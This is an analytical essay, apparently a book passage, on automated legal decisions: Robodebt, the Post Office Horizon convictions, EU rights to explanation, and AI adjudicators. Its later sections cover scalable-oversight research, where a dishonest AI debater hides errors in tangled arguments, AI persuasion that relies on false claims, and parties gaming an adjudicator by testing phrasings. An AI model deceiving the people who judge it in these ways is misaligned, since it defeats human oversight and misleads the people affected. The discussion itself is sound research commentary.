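Debt collection better illustrates what happens when one side brings cases in bulk. Here the individual is the defendant, so she only has to respond in time. According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2024), a US research organisation, companies filed at least 2 million debt collection lawsuits in state courts in 2022, and perhaps as many as 4.7 million, since many court records don't identify the type of case. In the places where Pew's staff had worked with the courts, 60% to 70% of debt cases ended in a default judgment,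 meaning the company won because the defendant did not take part. In Oregon, only 4% of defendants formally took part. *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022), also from Pew, puts the share of defaults at up to 82%.

Some people sued over a debt never receive the court papers. Others can't tell who is suing them, because the original lender has sold the debt to a company they have never heard of. In many states, defendants must file a formal written answer within tight deadlines and can't just turn up and explain, according to David McClendon, a consultant at the research firm January Advisors, quoted in The Journalist's Resource.

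A default judgment can cost people part of their wages without establishing that they owe the money, although many of those who default probably do. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she hadn't known about.

Lawyers seem to help defendants in debt cases. Pew's *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) cites studies in which defendants with a lawyer were more likely to win outright or settle, although people with a good defence may also be more likely to find a lawyer. Nearly all the companies that sue have lawyers, compared with fewer than 4% of the people they sue.

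Debt lawsuit filings grew quickly in 2025. St. Louis County in Missouri had nearly twice as many as in 2019. In the four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed almost five times as many as in 2019 and accounted for 23% of the total. The Pew Charitable Trusts link the rise to inflation and record household debt, not to AI.

Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require debt collectors to file documents showing that they are suing the right person for the right amount, and require courts to check them. The requirement is sensible, but research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which have similar rules, suggests that courts there may not examine the documents thoroughly and may therefore be granting claims without merit. A clerk with 500 files, like the pensioner with ten million entries, has more to read than one person can check carefully.

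### Having to prove the computer wrong

In most legal systems, whoever claims money has to prove that it is due. If you say that I owe you 1,000 dollars but have no evidence, I only have to turn up to win. Automation can reverse this without any change to the rule, when a government or company uses a program to decide that someone owes money, demands the money or simply takes it, and leaves that person to show that the program was wrong.

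Australia's Robodebt scheme sought to recover welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how it worked. The program took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It then compared this average with what she had reported earning in each fortnight she received benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had reported correctly, and if she couldn't, it demanded money back.

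Suppose a waiter earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, or 26,000 dollars, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and reported that she had earned nothing in them. Her average for the year was 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so by this method she appeared to have concealed 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she was out of work. The resulting debt was false, even though the tax record and her reports were both accurate.

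Robodebt required only division, not AI, but it made people find evidence they had no reason to keep. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients searching for bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year.

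Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number at more than 440,000.

In 2014, before the scheme began, the government's own lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. It still took over four years to stop the practice. People who later challenged the scheme used three of the four routes in the table.

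People who went to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia mentions numerous first-level rulings against income averaging, but the department kept using it on everyone else. Each win cleared only one person's debt, and the next person had to start again, usually without knowing that anyone had won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important first-level rulings on social security and alerting senior officials to those that raised significant legal issues.

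A regulator can demand records from an agency, but it has to know which records to ask for. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, looked into the scheme in early 2017, while the department had it on pause after heavy public criticism. That April he concluded that it was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

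People finally got their money through a group action that began in 2019. In September of that year the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, told the government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It settled the group action in 2020 and cancelled the debts. A further settlement of 475 million Australian dollars in September 2025 brought the total redress to about 2.4 billion, including the refunded and cancelled debts.

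In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission's 57 recommendations included giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear path to review, with a plain-language explanation of the process, and opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts. I suspect expert access would have mattered most, because an expert would soon have spotted the mistake of dividing a seasonal worker's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

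In the British Post Office cases, a rule of evidence reversed the burden in a different way. From 1999 the Post Office used accounting software called Horizon in its branches. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office privately prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts wrongly convicted more than 700 of them between 2000 and 2015, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

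Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Post Office argued for the change. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The barrister Paul Marshall traces the change to the false beliefs that most computer errors are obvious to the user and that most come from what the user typed. A subpostmaster who saw a shortfall on the screen could not tell whether it came from a bug, theft or her own mistake.

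In principle, she could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office held the evidence and knew of bugs that it did not disclose. The subpostmasters did not establish that Horizon was unreliable until 2019, through a group action led by Alan Bates. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than 100 million pounds trying to stop them. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute.

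The presumption still appears to be the law. The government's call for views on it, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), has closed, and the Solicitors Journal still described the presumption as current afterwards. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* gives a fair reason for caution. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, cases involving thousands of text messages could slow down badly, so a reform might need to separate ordinary messages from software-generated results. The ministry also points out that no rule about computers would stop a party from misleading the court.

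The consultation covered only criminal trials. If a civil court applied a similar presumption to the company's books, the pensioner would need evidence of a fault before the court would consider her challenge, and she might need the court's help to get that evidence.

### Rights to an explanation and to human review

European law gives people some ways around this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes about a person with no real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on her. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with her requires it, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or her consent, she can demand a human review, give her side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law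 must protect her interests.

In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and the ruling meant she could rely on Article 22 against the agency. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Without the ruling, a credit agency could have argued that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could have argued that a person had clicked the button.

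Article 15 of the same law entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the credit agency had used her data to reach its result. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

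This helps people understand a decision more than it helps them verify it. Suppose the agency tells a woman that she would have passed with an income 10% higher. She can understand that at once, but she would have to either trust that it is true or get a court to examine the program. The Austrian customer did a lot of work over a 10-euro contract. She had already won an order for the information in Austria, but the authority responsible for enforcing it had decided that the agency had done enough.

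Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. The system must be one that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people for credit, jobs or public benefits. The decision must also seriously affect the person in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but this article doesn't give her a right to human review.

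Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses that matter here. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act from most of those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. It is safer to assume that people can't count on it before December 2027.

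| Rule | What a person can demand |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of a fully automated decision, a chance to give her side, and a way to contest it |
| The SCHUFA ruling | The same protection against the firm that produced a score, if the final decision depended heavily on it |
| GDPR, Article 15, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An understandable account of how the firm used her data to get the result |
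| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's part in a decision, even if a person made it |

If an EU country had run Robodebt, people could probably have invoked the GDPR, because a program calculated the debts. Article 86 of the AI Act would probably not have helped them, because the Act's definition of AI excludes simple calculations written by hand. An hour of human review for each of the 440,000 people would have taken about 250 full-time staff one year, which would have cost little compared with the 2.4 billion dollars in redress.

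The pensioner gets less from these rules than the waiter would. A sale missing from a company's books is hardly a decision about her, 400 dollars a year may not count as a serious effect, and the AI Act's list does not include revenue-sharing contracts. She would have to rely on her contract and any records a court ordered the company to produce.

### When suing becomes cheap

At 50 dollars a case, suing makes sense for the pensioner and for a great many other people. Suppose a court receives and decides 1,000 cases a month. If cheap AI help then raises filings to 1,500 a month and the court still decides 1,000, the backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 6,000 after a year. The court would need six months to decide those cases, so a person who files at that point would wait six months. After two years, the wait would be a year.

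She then spends less money but waits longer. The company can probably bear the delay more easily than she can, and it keeps her 400 dollars in the meantime.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 11.33% of plaintiffs had no lawyer. Afterwards the share was 16.94%, and it reached 22.30% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. The share had barely moved for years before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year.

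Self-represented people filed 55% more cases per quarter on average than before, which is close to the rise in the invented court. But total filings rose by only 2.9%, partly because cases with lawyers fell slightly, so the federal courts' workload has not grown by anything near 50%. The increase in self-represented filings held up after adjusting for the pandemic, the district and the type of case, but other things also changed after 2022, so the timing doesn't prove that AI caused it. Federal courts also hear few 400-dollar disputes, so these figures are weak evidence about small claims courts.

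Cohen-Sasson looked for traces of AI in 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs, because it was not possible to see who had used it. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that AI systems tend to overuse. Some complaints from before 2022 also scored highly, so the measure counts only the increase in high-scoring complaints over that earlier level. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court form, the increase equalled 13.9% of those filed after ChatGPT's release.

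The complaints with high scores looked more professional, with 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.40 in the others, but they did no better in court. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with high scores and 53.6% of the rest. More of the high-scoring cases also ended before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the high-scoring cases that reached a clear judgment, against 8.4% of the others, but only 47 high-scoring cases got that far, so the difference may well be due to chance.

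AI systems may have helped people make weak cases look better, including some that a lawyer would have turned away, sometimes rightly. Or people with weaker cases may have been more likely to use AI. The data can't separate the two explanations. Even if the win rate doesn't improve, more people could win because more people file, and Cohen-Sasson notes that being heard has some value even to a person who loses.

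It is less clear whether the new plaintiffs are the people who most needed help. First-time filers were more common among the high-scoring complaints (79.4% against 70.2%), which is encouraging. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive the filing fee because they were poor fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the increase does not seem to come mainly from people who can't afford the fee.

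Early dismissals take less of a judge's time than trials do, so a queue of mostly weak cases would move faster than the simple calculation suggests. Courts can also use AI. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on software that helps staff check the documents in debt cases. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that in preliminary tests, staff using it made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time. If a court could save 33% of the time on everything it does, it could decide about 1,490 cases a month instead of 1,000, and the backlog would almost disappear. But checking documents is only part of the work, and hearing the parties may be much harder to speed up.

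The court would have to decide 2,000 cases a month, twice as many as it does now, to clear its backlog of 6,000 within a year while 1,500 new ones arrived each month. Few governments would pay for twice as many judges, so AI adjudicators are tempting.

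## Checking a ruling written by an AI

Suppose an AI adjudicator dismisses the pensioner's $400 claim in three pages of plain English, which she can read in ten minutes. The ruling finds that the missing entries were transfers to a sister company, holds that such transfers are not "revenue" under her contract, and cites an earlier case about the same phrase. Before she decides whether to appeal, she needs to know whether the ruling is right, and it could be wrong in four places.

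| Part of the ruling | What could be wrong | What she needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found | Some of the "transfers" were sales to ordinary customers | The bank records and invoices behind the finding |
| Rule applied | The earlier case doesn't exist, or a later court overruled it | The text of the case, and later cases that mention it |
| Reasoning | The ruling ignores a clause that counts sales through sister companies | Her contract, and someone who can argue about what it means |
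| Like cases | Another investor with the same clause won last month | Other rulings by the same AI |

The citation is the easiest to check. Courts already receive AI-written filings that cite invented cases, but a second program can look up a case in seconds. Telling whether the case supports the point takes more skill. The facts are harder to check, because she needs the same company records that she lacked when she was looking for the breach. Nobody can check the last item from a single ruling, because that requires seeing how the AI decided other people's claims, and arbitration awards are usually private. Fuller's requirement that officials apply the rules as declared has little effect if nobody can make that comparison.

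A clear, well-organised ruling used to be modest evidence that the judge had understood the case, since it is hard to write clearly about something without understanding it. An AI system can write an equally polished ruling for either side. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts an arms race in which judges use AI to make their opinions more persuasive and the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. That cynicism would hurt right-holders too, because someone who wins a sound ruling needs others to believe it.

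An AI's stated reasons for a ruling may also differ from what produced the result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner said that AI systems give plausible legal arguments, but that it isn't clear those arguments drive their decisions. He thinks human judges also have an "official story" that differs from how they decide. A lawyer can still test whether the stated reasons support the result, but can't tell from a single ruling whether the AI tends to favour whichever side files first.

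### An arbitrator with an AI draft

Some people already receive rulings that began as an AI draft. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private arbitrations, opened its "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
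2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI produces a timeline and summaries of the whole case, and the parties can comment on them for the arbitrator.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses them, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues it.

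The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on its own past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. At launch, the association limited the system to two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, and promised to expand it later to other industries and larger claims (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It still describes the system's results only for that first group of cases.

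The American Arbitration Association claims that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost 35% to 45% less. These are its own figures, and it doesn't say how many cases they come from or what it compared them with. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which it published in October 2025, gave the same time saving and "35% or greater" cost savings from early testing, before the launch. Even if the figures are right, small claims would still not be worth bringing. An arbitration that cost 1,500 dollars would still cost between 825 and 975 dollars, more than twice what the pensioner is owed.

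The validation steps protect the parties. If the AI has mistaken an invoice for a receipt, the party who sent the invoice can say so before anyone relies on the mistake. But the parties never see the AI's analyses of the key issues or its draft award, so the loser can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. Ordinary arbitrators don't share their drafts either, but here the AI writes the draft, and the association holds the arbitrator responsible for finding its mistakes.

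Knowing how often arbitrators change the drafts would help, but that number would be ambiguous by itself. If they changed one draft in 1,000, the AI might be excellent or the arbitrators might have stopped reading closely. The association could test how closely the arbitrators read by planting known mistakes in practice drafts and counting how many they catch.

The same test would be useful wherever the law gives people a right to human review. A reviewer who has 15 minutes for each file and sees only the AI's summary can legally change the decision, but she is unlikely to notice when she should.

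### How AI judges have done in experiments

For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, much like the law students in the earlier experiment. The judges had been influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a "formalist".

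Posner and Saran's second study, "Silicon Formalism", tested GPT-5 against 61 federal judges. They had to decide which state's law applied when a passenger was injured in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the study varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

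An AI can get a perfect score only on questions that the researchers know how to mark. A right-holder might still prefer a formalist AI, because her payments are safer with a judge who applies the contract whatever he thinks of pensioners who own shares in companies. But she might regret that choice if the company wrote the contract. If a clause counts each monthly statement as accepted one minute after it arrives, a formalist AI may enforce it, whereas a human judge might look for a reason not to. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

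AI systems do worse when they have to write a whole judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average, 72% of what they wrote was factually correct, but their score for legal reasoning was below 40%. A losing party would find such a ruling hard to assess, because most of the facts she could check would be true.

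Small changes in the wording of a question can also change an AI's answer. In one American case, a court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy, and one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked AI systems what the word meant. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers are stable by asking 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes, with each question worded in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", another asked "no or yes", and others added a negative or swapped the order of the options. These changes often reversed the answer. The models' answers also matched those of 1,338 ordinary English speakers only moderately at best.

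Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, had earlier found similar instability. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took five contract scenarios from work by two scholars who favour using AI in interpretation, and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. The models' answers varied considerably with the phrasing, and choosing a different model or training method did not remove the problem. In a lawsuit, the parties would choose the phrasing. A company that can test 2,000 versions of its argument on a copy of the AI adjudicator before filing will file the one that wins most often.

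*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use by judges. The evidence of instability comes mostly from older or smaller models and from questions that demanded a one-word answer. Of the 15 models that Purushothama and colleagues tested, 14 were openly downloadable and the other was GPT-4. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that newer models may be steadier, but it came from variations on a single case, so it shows little about how GPT-5 would handle 2,000 paraphrases by a party trying to win.

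### Should a persuasive ruling be enough?

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argued that people should accept an AI as a judge if its opinions are persuasive. He starts from the idea that people should assess a judge's output, whatever process produced it. They should also compare an AI with the average human it would replace, since human judges make mistakes too.

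He proposes a competition in which an AI and, say, ten ordinary human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experienced retired judges reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as those of the average human judge. To decide a case, the AI would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome, then choose the outcome with the most persuasive opinion.

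Volokh tests an AI's legal opinions by whether they persuade, not whether they are correct, because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct. In his view, a panel member who is persuaded has concluded that the result is legally right, and nobody can reasonably ask more of an opinion. He acknowledges that persuasion can be manipulative, but expects retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of listening to advocates. To test how the AI finds facts, he would use cases where the organisers already know what happened. He also worries about people hacking AI judges or exploiting their glitches.

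Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, should welcome machines that do it better. People could also ask his imagined "Judge.AI" in advance how it would rule. This would help the pensioner a great deal, because she could ask what "revenue" meant before she signed.

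*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study so far to Volokh's competition, though it tested teaching rather than judging. In it, 16 American law professors wrote short answers to students' questions about contract law, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from an AI. They chose the AI's answer over a colleague's in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12% of the professors' answers. The two AI systems used Google models from 2025. The team then had another AI rank newer models, and all of them ranked above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first.

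A short answer for a student is much easier to write than a ruling on disputed evidence, but the professors were expert readers, and they agreed with one another more than chance or a shared liking for AI would explain. So it seems an AI could win Volokh's competition, though it is less certain that a win would prove his point.

Volokh judged that an IBM system failed to beat a finalist from the world debating championships in a public debate in February 2019. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds,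 and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems shifted it by a further 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, an AI raised over three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. When a larger share of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

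This is a problem for Volokh's argument, because if false claims persuade as well as true ones, software that picks the most persuasive opinion has no particular tendency to pick an accurate one. A reader may agree with a ruling simply because it made 37 points where a human judge would have made 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues, however, tested members of the public rather than judges. The participants chatted online with an AI about policy for a median of 14 minutes, with nobody arguing the other side. Volokh's retired judges would compare rival opinions, could look up the cases, and would leave the facts to a separate test. They might do much better, and somebody should run the experiment. The pensioner has more in common with the people in the study. If the AI's ruling convinces her that she deserved to lose, that is little evidence that she did. Most of the AI's effect on opinions had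 worn off when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but by then a deadline to appeal would probably have passed.

In the study, the advantage disappeared when the AI wrote less and more slowly, so a court could take the simple precaution of limiting the length of AI-written opinions and requiring a reference to the record for each factual claim. Volokh's competition should have a word limit too. Of the style features that Salinas and colleagues measured, only length was clearly associated with winning, though style explained only part of the AI's lead.

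### A person who answers for the ruling

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that a legal decision, whatever its outcome, is legitimate only if a responsible person gives reasons for it in language. As an example of law without such reasons, he describes a red-light camera that fines a driver and takes the money from her bank account, with no appeal. No biased official is involved, but someone still wrote the camera's program, and the driver has nobody to question about it. He accepts software that assists lawyers and judges, and even a chatbot that issues fishing licences.

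Much of Pasquale's article is about turning law into computer code, in which words like "reasonable" are hard to express. Language models handle such words easily, so his objection about language is weaker than it was in 2019, but his objection about responsibility is as strong as it was then. A litigant can complain about a human judge, a higher court can criticise the judge by name, and in serious cases the authorities can remove the judge. An AI adjudicator doesn't lose salary or reputation when it gets a case wrong.

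If someone had established that a responsible judge is wrong 20% of the time and an unaccountable program 5% of the time, Volokh could rightly reply that the judge is worse for the pensioner. Without a way to measure errors, having someone responsible for the ruling is one of the few protections she has. But a person who signs AI drafts without checking them is responsible only in the sense that people can blame her afterwards. Pasquale's requirement therefore depends on whether a human can check the work of an AI that reasons better than she does.

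### Can a weaker judge check a stronger reasoner?

Checking an answer is sometimes easy even when finding it is hard. Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 10,403, but anyone with a pencil can check that 101 and 103 do. Finding a mathematical proof may take a genius, but if the author writes out every step in a formal language, a simple program can check them all.

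A checker can also get help from a second AI. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge pick the winner. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

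In the pensioner's case, the company's AI might start by stating the total that customers paid on a certain day. Her AI says that the true total is 110 dollars higher. The company's AI must then give separate totals for the first and second five million payments. At least one of these must be too low, so her AI picks it, and the company's AI must split that half again. After 24 rounds, a single payment is left. The judge compares it with one bank record and knows which side was wrong, without reading the other 9,999,999.

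Experiments with debate between AI systems have had some success. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes debates about stories that the judges could not read, although they could rely on verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Hackenburg's study gives reason to fear the opposite, but the judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because each debater had an opponent.

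Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested more kinds of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Both studies used models now well out of date, so the general pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages.

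Disputes about facts often fit the successful pattern, because the company has records that the judge hasn't seen, but disputes about what the law means fit it badly. Halving the payments works because a total is the sum of its parts, so an error in the total can be traced to particular payments. Whether transfers to a sister company count as "revenue" depends on the contract's wording and purpose, earlier cases and perhaps fairness, all weighed together, so the answer doesn't rest on any single line.

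Legal arguments differ from proofs in two further ways. First, an exception that a legal argument left out can defeat it even if every step is correct, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else is true. A checker therefore has to look for what is missing as well as read what is there. Second, a legal question sometimes has no unique answer. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that precedents may support several possible rules equally well, in which case judges choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Two honest AIs could debate such a case without error and still not help the judge decide which rule to choose.

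Debate also has a weakness. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that, when debate was tested with people, a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knew it contained a mistake but couldn't find it. A company's AI might do this with an argument as complex as a commercial contract with 90 cross-referenced definitions.

### Repeat runs and random audits

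One way around this is to test the AI adjudicator without following its arguments. A court can run it on the same case as often as it likes, each time with no memory of the earlier runs, which isn't possible with a human judge.

An independent auditor can test an AI's rulings by drawing past cases at random, changing something that should not matter, such as a party's name or the order of the documents, and running each case again. If such changes would reverse 2% of rulings, 150 reruns give about a 95% chance of finding at least one reversal (1 − 0.98^150). If 300 reruns produce none, the true rate is probably below 1%. The auditor needs the exact version of the model that made each ruling, so whoever runs the court has to keep old versions.

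AI systems might do well in these tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude models proposed in two invented criminal cases with those of 123 retired judges, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. But an AI can be consistently wrong, and an adjudicator that misread "revenue" the same way in every case would pass every rerun. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which AI jurors in sexual assault cases were more consistent than human jurors but had the same psychological biases.

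To catch mistakes in an AI's rulings, experts have to examine some of them in full. If a court issues 100,000 rulings a year and lawyers spend ten hours on each of 200 chosen at random, the audit takes 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. If they find mistakes in 20, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The lawyers will disagree about some of the rulings, so at least two should read each one. An AI could help with the reading, but it would need checking too. Salinas and colleagues found that their AI evaluator matched the majority of professors about as well as the best-matching professor did, but they warn that such evaluators tend to favour long answers and answers written by models from their own family.

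This kind of audit would give Volokh the comparison he needs if the lawyers also examined 200 rulings by human judges, without knowing which rulings the AI wrote. It would help the pensioner less, because she would learn that about one ruling in ten is wrong but not whether hers is.

A person who loses could find out how close her case was by having the AI decide it again. She could have the right to 20 reruns, with someone neutral rewording the submissions. If she loses all 20, an appeal on the same evidence is probably not worth her money, unless she thinks the AI has misunderstood the law. If she loses 11 and wins nine, the ruling against her was close to a coin toss, and a person should decide the case. Switching off the randomness in the model would make identical runs agree, but it would also hide how close the case was. Posner would also send close cases to a person. "I want a human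 to flip the coin so we can argue about it," he told his audience.

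## Enforcement by code, and how to undo it

If the pensioner wins her case, the court rules that the company owes her 400 dollars, but the company may still not pay. She then has to ask the court to enforce the ruling. A bailiff can take the company's goods and sell them, or the court can order the company's bank to hand over the money. The law usually limits this. In England, for example, bailiffs have to give notice before they come, and a debtor can keep the tools they need for work, up to a set value.

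Everyone involved has a chance to notice a mistake, such as a claim for a debt that the company paid last week or a bailiff sent to the wrong address. Involving them also adds cost and delay, which may put people off pursuing 400 dollars. A smart contract does the same job without any of these people.

### How a smart contract pays

Most smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared record of balances and payments. Many computers each keep a copy of the record and run the same programs, so no single owner can quietly change an entry. A tenant could use a smart contract to protect a deposit of 1,200 dollars:

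1. She sends the deposit to the program instead of to her landlord. After that, neither of them can touch it except as the program allows.
2. The program contains a condition. If 14 days pass after the end of the lease without a report of serious damage, the deposit goes to her. If there is such a report, it goes to the landlord.
3. The program cannot inspect the flat, so it relies on an outside data feed, known as an oracle. This might pass on the readings of a moisture sensor.
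4. After 14 days, someone, probably the tenant, sends a message that makes the program check its condition. All the computers run the check, get the same result and update the balances.

No official has to act. Without the smart contract, a tenant whose landlord kept the deposit for no good reason would have to sue for it. With it, she gets her money on day 15, and a landlord who thinks he deserves it has to sue her. This helps the weaker party, but only if the money is in the program from the start. A program can't collect 1,200 dollars from an empty account or make a landlord repair the heating.

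If the sensor breaks and reports a flood that never happened, the program pays the landlord. The same happens if a programmer writes the condition backwards. The computers all get the same result because they run the same program on the same data, so matching results are not evidence that the flat was flooded. The tenant still has to sue, with 1,200 dollars less to live on.

A smart contract could also pay the pensioner her 1% every month, so the company could no longer stall. But if the program took the revenue figure from the company's books, it would still underpay her by 400 dollars a year.

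### The DAO

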